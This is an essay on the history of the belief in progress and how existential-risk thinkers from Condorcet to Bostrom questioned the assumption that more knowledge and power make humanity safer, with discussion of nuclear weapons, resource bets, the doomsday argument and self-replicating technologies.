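# Belief in progress and its critics among existential-risk thinkers

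## The belief in progress and what it claims

The belief in progress is the view that growing knowledge improves human life and will keep doing so. Its strong form adds that the improvement is inevitable. European writers developed the idea in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and it became a popular belief in the nineteenth. World wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage then made it look naive to many philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* recounts.

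From the 1990s, people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) made a separate criticism. They questioned the assumption that a civilization with more knowledge and power is safer by default. They did not dispute most of the belief in progress, and many of them expected great things of technology.

The historian J. B. Bury, in *The Idea of Progress* (1920), defined the belief as the idea that civilisation "has moved, is moving, and will move in a desirable direction". A believer in this sense must expect improvement to continue indefinitely, not just think that life has got better since the Stone Age. Bury insisted that whether the idea is true is a question of fact, which good will cannot settle. He thought nobody could prove or disprove it, and called belief in it an act of faith.

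### From Bacon to Spencer

Francis Bacon wrote in *First Book of Aphorisms* (1620) that "human knowledge and human power meet in one," because a person who does not know the cause cannot produce the effect. In *Aphorism Concerning the Interpretation of Nature*, he argued that people would make many more useful discoveries if they searched in an orderly way, since they had already stumbled on many while busy with something else.

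Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later a minister of Louis XVI, turned this into a theory of history. In a 1750 discourse at the Sorbonne, *On the Successive Advances of the Human Mind*, he contrasted plants and animals, which reproduce the same forms over and over, with human beings, who change from one age to the next. In his view, people share their ideas and leave them to their successors as a growing inheritance, so humanity is, in the words of his *Notes on Universal History*, "ever marching onwards to its perfection". He did not expect progress to be smooth, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that even war and conquest could help in the long run by uniting scattered peoples.

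Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), asked whether history, which looks like folly and destructiveness up close, has a pattern when viewed as a whole. He proposed that nature has a "secret plan" to produce a just constitution within states and lawful relations between them, because human capacities can develop fully only under those conditions. In his account, people want company but also want their own way, and the resulting friction drives them to work, invent and finally accept law. States accept law more slowly, forming a league only after wars and armaments have exhausted them.

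Readers of Kant disagree about how certain he was of all this. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, James Hughes (2010) reads him as arguing that progress is inevitable. Hughes retold this history to question the optimism of his fellow transhumanists, who advocate using technology to extend human capacities and lifespan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports scholars who read the plan as a working assumption, adopted so that hope and responsible action make sense. The second reading fits Kant's text better on at least one point, since he said that experience reveals "something, but very little" of nature's path.

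Auguste Comte and Herbert Spencer were more certain of progress. Comte held that thought passes through a theological stage, then a metaphysical one, and finally a scientific one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw this development as the cause of improvement in general. He expected ethics and politics to become sciences too. Spencer, writing in Victorian England, regarded progress as a necessity of nature. *The Idea of Progress in the Nineteenth Century* describes the end point of such theories as a moving balance between individual and society, which would come about either by itself or by design.

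### Condorcet's *Sketch*

The fullest statement of the belief is *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* by the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and politician. He wrote it while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution and died in a cell in 1794. The book appeared the next year.

Condorcet's *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* (English edition, 1796) divides history into ten epochs. The first three run from wandering hordes through herding to farming and the alphabet. The fourth covers Greece up to about the time of Alexander, the fifth covers the sciences from then until their decline, and the sixth covers the decline itself, down to the Crusades. Learning revives in the seventh. The eighth begins with printing and ends when science and philosophy throw off authority. The ninth runs from Descartes to the French Republic,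 and the tenth is the future.

Condorcet knew that knowledge can go backwards, and he devoted a whole epoch of his history to its decline. But he claimed that this could not happen again. He thought Greek learning had perished because peoples communicated too little with each other, and that once many nations share the same knowledge, no single tyrant or conqueror can destroy it.

He also explained how knowledge could keep growing even if people's mental capacity did not. As facts multiply, people group them under more general facts and find simpler ways to express them, so an ordinary student can understand what once took a genius. In the *Sketch*'s last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he wrote that a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more mathematics than Newton had. Better science also improves teaching, which produces more scientists. He estimated that barely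 one gifted person in fifty got the necessary education at the time, even in the most enlightened countries.

The claim that knowledge makes people good depends on a theory of why they do wrong. Condorcet attributed most bad conduct to mistakes about one's own interest, and crime to bad laws and institutions. He believed knowledge would correct both, because nature had joined "truth, happiness, and virtue" by an unbreakable chain. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it doesn't account for people who understand the consequences of an act well and want them anyway.

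Condorcet called the whole process "indefinite perfectibility". According to a note in Keith Michael Baker's translation, *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, the French word meant betterment and did not imply arrival at perfection. "Indefinite" had two meanings, which Condorcet explained using the average length of life. Supposing that it always rises, it could approach a ceiling that it never passes, though nobody knows where that ceiling is. Or there could be no ceiling, in which case it will eventually exceed any number of years, however large. He said that nobody yet knew which of the two meanings applied to humanity.

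Condorcet wrote that progress "can never be retrograde" as long as the earth keeps its place in the universe and the laws of that system bring about neither "a general overthrow" of the globe ("a general cataclysm" in a modern translation that Hughes quotes) nor changes that would deprive humanity of its present faculties and resources. This proviso covers both parts of the definition of existential risk, sudden destruction and a lasting loss of what human beings can do. But Condorcet allowed only for natural causes and made no exception for anthropogenic risk, which arises from human activity.

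Condorcet considered human-made reversals and dismissed them. He thought a new Tartar invasion might undo progress in Asia, but that such an invasion had become impossible. He expected war to fade as free peoples came to see it as a crime. Overpopulation is the most interesting case because the danger comes from progress itself. Better farming and health increase the population until it outgrows the food supply, which reverses the gains. Condorcet answered that this day was very distant and that later generations might make food in ways he could not imagine. Even if the limit arrived, he argued, reason would by then have advanced alongside the sciences, and people would choose to have fewer children. Thomas Malthus wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) partly in reply.

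Condorcet's answer works only if wisdom comes before the danger, and the only reason he gave for expecting that order was his general confidence that the two advance together. That assumption may be harmless for a danger that builds up over centuries, but it is much less safe for one that a single discovery could create.

### Four claims and three strengths

Condorcet and his successors treated four claims as one: that knowledge accumulates, that knowledge gives power, that power improves welfare, and that power makes humanity safer. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and a person can hold each with more or less confidence.

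| Claim | Possible | Likely | Inevitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge accumulates | Later generations can know more than earlier ones | They usually will, though learning has declined before | Nothing people do can stop the growth |
| Knowledge gives power | Some discoveries let people do new things | Most large bodies of knowledge find a use in time | Every advance in knowledge extends what people can do |
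| Power improves welfare | People can use it to relieve want and disease | Its benefits will outweigh its harms | More power must make life better |
| Power makes humanity safer | People can use it to remove dangers | It will remove more danger than it adds, unless something interferes | More power must leave humanity less exposed to disaster |

Writers on existential risk dispute one part of the belief, the "likely" version of the fourth claim, which is the safer-by-default assumption. Hardly anyone denies the "possible" version, since a civilization without telescopes and rockets could do nothing about an asteroid.

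Confidence also falls with each claim in the chain. The argument from the growth of knowledge to safety depends on the first, second and fourth claims. Someone who thinks each of these is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the probability that all three are true at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

The history of smallpox shows how a person can accept three of the claims and doubt the fourth. Condorcet predicted that better medicine would end contagious disease, and he was right about smallpox. Edward Jenner tested cowpox as protection against smallpox in 1796, later physicians learned to produce and deliver the vaccine on a huge scale, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Knowledge grew, it gave people power over a virus, and they used that power to save a very large number of lives. But the last person to die of smallpox,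 Janet Parker, died in 1978, the year after the last natural case. The virus came from a research laboratory in the Birmingham building where she worked. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold official stocks. Most people now have no immunity because routine vaccination has ended, and some of what virologists learn in order to defeat a virus would also help someone make one.

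Someone can count the eradication of smallpox among the best things human beings have ever done and still be unsure whether the science behind it has raised or lowered the chance of a far worse pandemic. Measures of welfare such as long lives and plentiful food mostly reflect how life usually goes, so they are poor evidence about existential safety, which depends on the worst thing that might happen, perhaps only once.

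### Early doubters and a religious inheritance

Early doubters disputed different parts of the belief in progress. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, on the usual reading, thought the savage better off than the civilized man, and so denied that power improves welfare. Kant partly agreed, writing that Rousseau was "not far wrong" as long as states had not formed their union. Denis Diderot questioned whether progress was permanent. In *D'Alembert's Dream* (1769), which Hughes quotes, he wondered whether everything might be tending towards an inert sediment, and warned that short-lived beings mistakenly take things to be immortal.

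Evolution gave both sides new material. In 1859, in a passage that Hughes also reproduces, Charles Darwin noted that the chain of descent had never broken and that no cataclysm had ever desolated the whole world, and inferred "a secure future of equally inappreciable length". This is a poor inference, because one could write the same of any lineage until the day it died out. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's defender, was more sober in 1888, arguing that evolution adapts living things to their conditions and that the change may be upward or downward depending on those conditions.

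Many people found progress certain despite the mixed evidence, and they may have inherited that certainty from Christianity. Historians disagree about this. Bury stressed the break with earlier thought. In his account, the Greeks mostly believed in decline or in endless cycles, while Augustine thought history served to save a small part of humanity in another world and would have been complete had it ended in his lifetime. Bury also held that progress has to come from human nature, because an advance that depends on God's will is Providence. Carl Becker (1932) saw continuity instead, and Hughes cites him for the view that faith in progress is a secularized form of the Christian expectation of the end times. Robert Nisbet (1979) disputed the idea's novelty on other grounds, pointing to precedents well before the Enlightenment.

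Turgot's career fits Becker's view fairly well. He was a theology student in 1750, and according to Liberty Fund's *Turgot and Enlightened Progress* he wrote a companion dissertation on the benefits that Christianity had brought to mankind. Bury conceded that Christian theology broke with the cyclical view of history and, for the first time, gave the whole of history a meaning and a desirable goal, so he and Becker disagree less than it seems. A religious origin would not make the belief in progress false, but it would help explain why people felt so sure of the outcome.

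In *An illusion with a future*, the political philosopher John Gray (2004) accepted the Christian ancestry of the belief in progress and added an objection that bears on whether the belief is true. He argued that science is cumulative but ethics and politics are not. A published scientific result stays available to everyone. The skills by which people keep the peace or restrain the powerful are practical, so each generation has to learn them again and can easily lose them. Human needs conflict, as do values such as justice and mercy, and no discovery will change that. Growing knowledge therefore adds to human power without making people wiser in using it, and Gray allowed that the long-run effect might be an uninhabitable earth. In the terms of the table, he held the first two claims about as firmly as Condorcet did and rejected the other two. He thought that nothing short of an unimaginable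 catastrophe could stop the advance of science.

Gray accepted that things have sometimes improved, and he raised the abolition of slavery as an objection to his own view. Philosophers who defend a more modest idea of progress could make a stronger objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kitcher treats moral rules as a kind of social technology, which groups refine over many generations to deal with failures of cooperation. If he is right, law and custom can store moral learning much as libraries store science, and Gray's contrast between science and ethics is too stark. But the worry about safety requires only a weaker version of Gray's claim, that ethics grows more slowly than power.

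### Why extinction hardly came up

None of the eighteenth-century writers considered the possibility that humanity might destroy itself completely. Kant came close when he asked whether discord might end by "annihilating civilization", but he set the thought aside because it would mean nature as a whole had no purpose. He described the species in passing as "immortal".

Others shared his view. Thomas Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, explains that people long thought no species could be lost permanently, because they assumed that the universe is inherently moral and that no real possibility stays unfulfilled for ever (the principle of plenitude). Plato described cataclysms that wiped out earlier civilizations, but he expected everything to come round again. Astronomy at first did little to change this view. According to *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible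 Extinction* (Moynihan 2020), educated people of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries believed in many worlds full of human-like beings, so they thought the universe could regrow whatever was lost with one planet.

Three sciences weakened these assumptions. Geology showed that the earth had a violent past, and by 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species. Students of population began to treat humanity as a single species. Probability theory let people reason about disasters that nobody had seen. In 1773 Joseph Lalande estimated the chance of a comet striking the earth, and in 1796 Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out that a small chance accumulates over time. If the risk is p each year, the probability of at least one strike in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in a million a year, this is about 63 per cent over a million years. Even Laplace thought that civilization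 would re-emerge after a strike.

Condorcet wrote in the middle of this change, which probably explains why his proviso includes a cataclysm, and why the cataclysm is a natural one. The earliest speculation Moynihan finds about humanity killing itself off is in an 1844 story by the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky, in which an overcrowded and exhausted world blows itself up. He argues that extinction became a policy question with nuclear weapons, and he traces the term "existential risk" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, objects that Moynihan tells this history as a triumph of Enlightenment reason, and so shares the optimism of the technologists he criticizes. This is a fair criticism of his tone, but it doesn't undermine his dates.

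Bury recognized that the belief in progress depends on a long future. If there were good reason to think the earth would be uninhabitable by 2000 or 2100, he wrote, the doctrine would lose its meaning. Astronomy reassured him, since the solar system seemed stable for an immense time to come. He was less calm in his preface, dated January 1920. Six years earlier, he observed, many people would have found it almost fantastic that Western civilization might break up through its own development, but they would now feel much less sure of that.

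## 1914–1990: War, nuclear weapons and the first doubts that science brings safety

Three years after Bury wrote that preface, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper on the future of science to a Cambridge society called the Heretics. The published version, *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (1924), opens with his memory of a battle in 1915, in which the smoke looked like the protagonist and the men like its servants. He also remembered watching a new star from a dance in India. Most of the guests who knew some astronomy attributed it to a collision. Haldane suggested that the inhabitants of some planet might have carried out a "too successful experiment in induced radio-activity". He was at least half joking, since later in the paper he doubted that induced radioactivity would ever be a commercial success.

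Haldane thought science changes which actions are right. He held that most virtues are a mean between two extremes, so a change in the scale of human power can turn a good act into a bad one. His examples were resignation in an epidemic, a religious virtue until people understood hygiene, and patriotism, which was admirable until people had modern weapons. He expected morals to catch up through suffering, because applied science magnifies an evil until ordinary people can no longer bear it. Chemists had made war so destructive that nations formed the League of Nations, and "another world-war or two" might convert the majority to a world state. If such a war ruined the chance, humanity could wait a couple of thousand years for another. He called the prospect hopeful only if people can adjust their morality to their powers, and said nobody could tell whether they would survive.

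The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) that science would mostly serve whoever already held power. He thought it helps people satisfy their desires without changing those desires. He compared human rivalry to the appetite of dogs, which overeat when they can because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger when food was scarce. Russell thought people had used the extra output of industry first to support a larger population, then for comfort, and finally for war.

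This directly answers Condorcet, who blamed bad conduct mainly on mistakes about one's own interest. Russell agreed that people make such mistakes but thought passion causes them. Someone who wants to injure a rival, for example, comes to believe that it will pay. More knowledge doesn't cure such errors. Russell imagined physiologists discovering an injection that makes rulers kind. The physiologists would use it for that purpose only if they were already kind themselves. Otherwise they would win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into recruits.

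Russell's only solid hope was that one group, "say the United States", would dominate the world and that its rule would slowly soften into an orderly world government. He added that the collapse of civilization might be preferable to this. Despite their disagreement, both men thought that force on a world scale might lead to world order.

Alfred Korzybski, in *Manhood of Humanity*, had already put the gap between power and wisdom into numbers in 1921. He was a Polish engineer, and he compared two series:

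- 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, where each term doubles the one before
- 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on, where each term adds two

By the tenth term, the first series has reached 1,024 and the second only 20. Korzybski thought science and technology grow like the first, because each invention leads to others, while law, ethics and government grow like the second or at best like a slow version of the first. In his view, the strain between them builds until war or revolution forces a readjustment, then builds again. His remedy was to study society with the methods of engineering.

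Malthus had used the same kind of contrast for population and food, both of which can be measured. Nobody has a unit for ethical progress, so Korzybski's series illustrate his claim without measuring anything. They still show how the danger could grow even while both kinds of knowledge improve.

### What the bomb changed

Haldane and Russell assumed that enough would survive a world war for people to learn from it or to govern the world. That was reasonable before the second half of the twentieth century. Until then, according to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), scientists had not agreed on any mechanism that could wipe out humanity, except the gradual running down of the universe under the second law of thermodynamics.

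Doubts that science brings safety grew in stages. Some physicists worried early on that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they soon dismissed the idea. The bombs of August 1945 destroyed two cities but did not threaten the species. Then the United States and the Soviet Union tested thermonuclear weapons (hydrogen bombs), which could be thousands of times more powerful. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Manhattan Project scientists had founded in 1945, moved its Doomsday Clock from seven minutes to midnight in 1947 to two minutes in 1953. The clock records the judgement of the people who set it, so it is evidence of little more than how worried they were. But their worry was new, because a scientific result had for the first time given its makers the means to endanger everyone.

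Russell set out the danger in a BBC talk, "Man's Peril", in December 1954, which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes as his most celebrated broadcast. The following July he, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists issued *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which led to the Pugwash conferences of scientists on nuclear arms. They distinguished between a disaster and the end of humanity. They wrote that the world might recover in a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died. They were more afraid of fallout, which had reached Japanese fishermen after the Bikini test and might spread much further. They reported that the best authorities agreed that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race".

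The signatories relied on expert opinion, observing that "the men who know most are the most gloomy", and gave no calculation or probability. Later research suggests that fallout alone would be unlikely to cause extinction, but nobody could rule that out in 1955, and their argument required only a small chance of it.

They also argued that banning the bomb would not be enough. Both sides would still know how to build hydrogen bombs, and would start again as soon as war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because the side without them would lose. The signatories therefore asked governments to renounce war itself, and welcomed disarmament only as a first step. They still thought "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom" was possible if people chose it.

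### Von Neumann's lost safety factor

A month earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) had given a more general reason for alarm in *Can we survive technology?*. He had contributed to the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. *Fortune* magazine published the essay in a series about what America would be like in 1980. According to The Free Press, the other contributors mostly expected a fabulous future.

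Von Neumann began with the fact that technology speeds up while human reaction times and habits stay much the same. People therefore use the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, and each advance affects a wider area. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, there was always more territory to expand into, and this room, which he called a "safety factor", absorbed the tensions that technology created. By 1955 technology's effects spanned the whole earth and no room was left, so in his view there would have been a crisis even if nobody had made a mistake.

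Weapons were the clearest example of the problem. Von Neumann feared that even a minor nuclear invention could now decide a war before the other side could devise a defence. Yet he wrote that technologies are "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly", immediately adding that their consequences tend to increase instability. He thus accepted that power improves welfare but denied that it makes humanity safer, a distinction few people before him had drawn so clearly.

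Von Neumann saw no way to stop, because the branches of technology and science depend on one another so closely that suppressing one for good would mean giving up all technological progress. "For progress there is no cure," he concluded. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann* quotes his advice, which was to rely instead on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". But if each of a hundred decisions is 99 per cent likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are is only about 37 per cent, so his advice is workable only if most mistakes leave time to correct them.

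According to the post, von Neumann thought that differential technological development (slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones) is bound to fail. That reading may go too far, because his argument is about suppressing a technology in the long run. It doesn't rule out delaying one for ten years, which, by his own account of weapons, could be long enough to prepare a defence.

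### Jonas's rule and its limits

In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that all earlier ethics had assumed a fixed human condition and a narrow range of action, in which people could be good by treating their neighbours well. He thought that once people's actions can alter the whole future of life, they have a duty to know much more about the consequences, and that they usually know too little.

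In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Hans Jonas argued that when survival is at stake, forecasts of doom should carry more weight than forecasts of benefit. He wrote that nobody may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). He called this method a "heuristics of fear". Dinneen (2014) reports in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that it is generally thought to have laid the foundation for the precautionary principle, the policy of restricting a possible danger before anyone has proved it.

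Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports some of Jonas's caution. Suppose a technology brings a benefit B unless it causes a catastrophe, which has probability p and would do harm L. The technology is worth having only if p is less than B / (B + L). If L is a million times B, p must be below about one in a million. Jonas went further, and his rule was that no benefit is large enough to justify risking the catastrophe.

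Taken literally, the rule forbids almost everything. The physicists who concluded that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere relied on calculations that could have contained a mistake, so the chance of disaster was never exactly zero. The rule also forbids inaction. Suppose research on a virus has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that ends civilization, but abandoning it leaves a 3 in 10,000 chance that a natural pandemic does. Both choices gamble with humanity's existence, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Taking the smaller risk is sensible, but it requires comparing probabilities, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

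Jonas objected more narrowly to staking everything on making life better, and he accepted that a leader may take an extreme risk to save a people from annihilation. On this reading, the rule allows dangerous research when doing nothing is worse. Applying it then requires telling rescue from improvement, and the atomic bomb shows how hard that is. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, so the work looked like a rescue. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but they still tested the bomb that July.

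Critics also called Jonas an eco-authoritarian because he suggested that an ecological crisis might call for a benevolent tyranny and even a "noble lie". Dinneen defends these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing course while they still have a choice. Even so, a permanent tyranny could destroy the "essence of man" that Jonas wanted to protect, so by his own rule people should fear tyranny as well as ecological crisis.

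Jonas also held that prophets of doom are trying to prevent what they predict, and that it is unfair to mock them when it doesn't happen. This is reasonable if people acted on the warning. Without that condition, his argument would excuse any failed forecast, including some bad ones from this period.

### Ehrlich, Simon and the five metals

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines occurred, but on a far smaller scale, partly because new crop varieties raised harvests. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, was more careful. They built a computer model that linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. If growth continued unchanged, the model reached a limit within a hundred years, and population and industry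 then collapsed. They collapsed because growth carries on past the limit before anyone feels the effects. When the researchers doubled the resources, the model still collapsed, this time because of pollution.

The economist Julian Simon replied that people solve shortages. A scarce material becomes expensive, and the high price rewards anyone who finds more of it, uses less or invents a substitute. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) he argued that people usually end up better off than if the shortage had never happened, and that human ingenuity is the most important resource. Haldane had made a similar argument about coal in 1923, predicting that its exhaustion would push people to store wind energy as liquid hydrogen.

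Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, yet the prices of all five metals fell in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost more than half its value.

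Simon was also lucky with his dates. Metal prices were high in 1980, recession cut demand soon afterwards, and an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists later simulated the wager for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 63 per cent of the time. This doesn't vindicate Ehrlich, because Simon's theory allows prices to rise for years before people respond, so a single decade is a poor test of it either way. The better evidence for Simon is that the world went on feeding and supplying a much larger population. Defenders of progress such as David Deutsch and Steven Pinker later emphasised Ehrlich's failed forecasts.

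We can't infer much about nuclear weapons from any of this. People can see a copper shortage coming from the price, and whoever relieves it gets paid. A nuclear war may come with only a few minutes' warning, and no market pays people for the wars they prevent. People can also recover and learn from a ten-year shortage of tin, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone. And while nobody is trying to undo the work of relieving a copper shortage, a government that finds a defence has a rival that will put equally clever people to work on defeating it.

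Simon's theory may even count against the safer-by-default assumption. If ingenuity makes whatever people want cheaper and more plentiful, it should do the same for weapons, since some people want them.

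## 1996–2003: Leslie, Joy, Bostrom and Rees on dangers created by new technology

After the Cold War, John Leslie, Bill Joy, Nick Bostrom and Martin Rees still feared nuclear war, and they thought science would keep producing new ways to destroy civilization, some of them much easier to obtain than a hydrogen bomb. Many other people assumed that the threat of annihilation had passed.

### Leslie's list and the doomsday argument

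Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, surveyed the dangers in his book *The End of the World* (1996). The engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced the list in his review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). It starts with risks that people already recognized, such as nuclear and biological war, ozone loss, greenhouse warming and disease. Next come natural disasters, such as asteroids and nearby supernovae, and then human-made disasters that few people had thought about, including accidents with genetic engineering, computers, high-energy physics and nanotechnology (the use of microscopic machines to make things). Leslie also listed some religious and philosophical ideas as threats. Leaving those aside, about two thirds of his 23 dangers come from human activity. We can't judge from this how likely any of them is, but the list covers far more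 than the single weapon that worried the signatories of 1955.

In *The end is nigh*, an article about the book, Leslie (1996) noted that when myxomatosis first reached Australia it killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits, and he asked whether something similar might hit human beings. He also worried that a particle accelerator might create a lump of "quark matter" that converts everything it touches. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays would already have caused such a disaster if it were possible. Leslie answered that cosmic rays would make only tiny lumps, high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they touched enough matter to grow. He may have been wrong about the physics, but he had found a gap in the argument, since a natural precedent is reassuring only if the experiment resembles it in every way that matters.

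From this survey Leslie guessed that humanity had about a 5 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries. He then raised the figure to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised in the early 1980s but not published. The population has grown so fast that roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today have an ordinary place in its history, but if it lasts for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when they did. A hypothesis becomes more credible when it makes what people observe less surprising, so Leslie argued that everyone should raise their estimate of the chance of early extinction. On these numbers, people are 1,000 times more likely to find themselves alive now if extinction comes soon (1/10 divided by 1/10,000), and by Bayes's theorem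 the odds of early extinction rise by the same factor. Odds of 1 to 19, which is 5 per cent, become 1,000 to 19, or about 98 per cent.

Leslie's estimate rose from 5 per cent to only 40 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 13 rather than the full 1,000. He weakened the argument because he thought the future might not be settled yet, in which case there may be no fact about how many people will ever live. Both the 5 per cent and the amount of weakening were matters of judgement. The starting figure matters a great deal, because someone who begins at one in 100,000 and applies the full factor of 1,000 still ends up at only about 1 per cent. The London Review of Books review of *The End of the World* made a similar point with a medical test that is 99 per cent reliable. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive still has less than a 1 per cent chance of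 having it.

Philosophers have not settled whether the doomsday argument works. According to *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, many of them had examined it closely without finding a simple flaw. Bostrom thought it might be sound in theory but that some of the conditions for applying it do not hold in humanity's case.

In the book, Leslie put the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which is the source of the 30 per cent risk that later writers attribute to him. They disagree about whether that figure takes the doomsday argument into account. Joy reported that the risk would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the argument, while Bostrom later described the 30 per cent as partly based on it. Bracewell complained that after so much technical discussion Leslie had simply said what he felt inclined to say. Leslie had declined to combine his separate probabilities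 because the total risk cannot exceed 100 per cent, but this is a problem only if one adds them. For independent risks one multiplies the chances of surviving each, so five risks of 10 per cent leave a 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, chance of surviving them all.

### Joy on self-replication and cheap access

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had helped create Unix and Java. He believed in material progress and wrote that the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably. He became alarmed in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book predicting that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robots. Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics threatened humanity in a way that earlier weapons had not.

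Joy's main reason was that engineered organisms, microscopic machines and robots could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a single replicator that doubled every hour would become almost 17 million in a day, so one escape from a laboratory could be disastrous. Joy knew about uncontrolled copying from computer networks, where at worst it disables a machine or takes down a service. He feared the same process in the physical world, where replicators might outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere.

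Joy's other reason was that more people would be able to use the new technologies. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to require neither rare materials nor large facilities, so individuals or small groups with the knowledge could use them. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication makes an attack easier still, because the attacker has to produce only the first copy.

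Joy thought the new technologies would be harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in secret laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and the same research would produce both cures and weapons. He also thought no one would notice when to stop, because each step was small and sensible by itself.

Joy considered leaving the earth and building defences, and rejected both. He thought leaving would abandon most people, and the survivors might take their problems with them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would be about as dangerous as the organisms and robots themselves.

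Joy concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a technology or a line of research because of its dangers. He wanted to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he never said exactly which kinds. He didn't want to abandon genetics altogether, since he thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took care. He was more specific about enforcement, which would require inspections of laboratories and online activity, new protection for trade secrets, and an ethical code under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report others who did it. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and freedom as a result.

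Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. This is a poor precedent, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspection system that could have caught it, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001. The example does show that a government may give up a weapon when it sees that others could copy it cheaply, but Joy needed every capable group to comply, including those that want to cause harm.

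His timetable was also wrong for nanotechnology. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything from atoms, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody had built one by 2020. The argument about access doesn't depend on that date, though it does require such technologies to become both powerful and cheap at some point.

### Bostrom on errors that nobody survives

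Joy feared three particular technologies, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave a reason for concern that applies to any technology powerful enough to end humanity's future. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents because these happened many times and left survivors, who changed their habits and laws. Even the world wars fit this pattern. As Bostrom pointed out, nobody can learn from an existential disaster this way, so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything goes wrong.

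Bostrom added that people may not fear existential disasters enough because they have never seen one. Existing institutions grew out of experience with smaller dangers, so they may not be suited to existential ones. Markets may also provide too little protection, because a reduction in existential risk benefits everyone, including those who refuse to pay for it. Future generations, who can't pay for it, would benefit most.

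This argument undermines the main historical reason for the safer-by-default assumption. Haldane expected people to improve their morals after suffering enough from applied science, and Simon expected them to solve shortages after prices rose. Both were describing trial and error, which has worked very well for most problems, but so far every error has left someone alive to correct it.

Some dangers can occur on a small scale first, which gives people a chance to learn from them. Bostrom noted that small meteors help scientists estimate the chance of large ones. A laboratory leak that kills a hundred people could teach a government to regulate laboratories before a leak kills billions. He thought most serious risks had no such precedent. His claim may be too strong for biotechnology, where accidents can be of any size, but it is plausible for a machine that either cannot copy itself in the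 wild or spreads everywhere.

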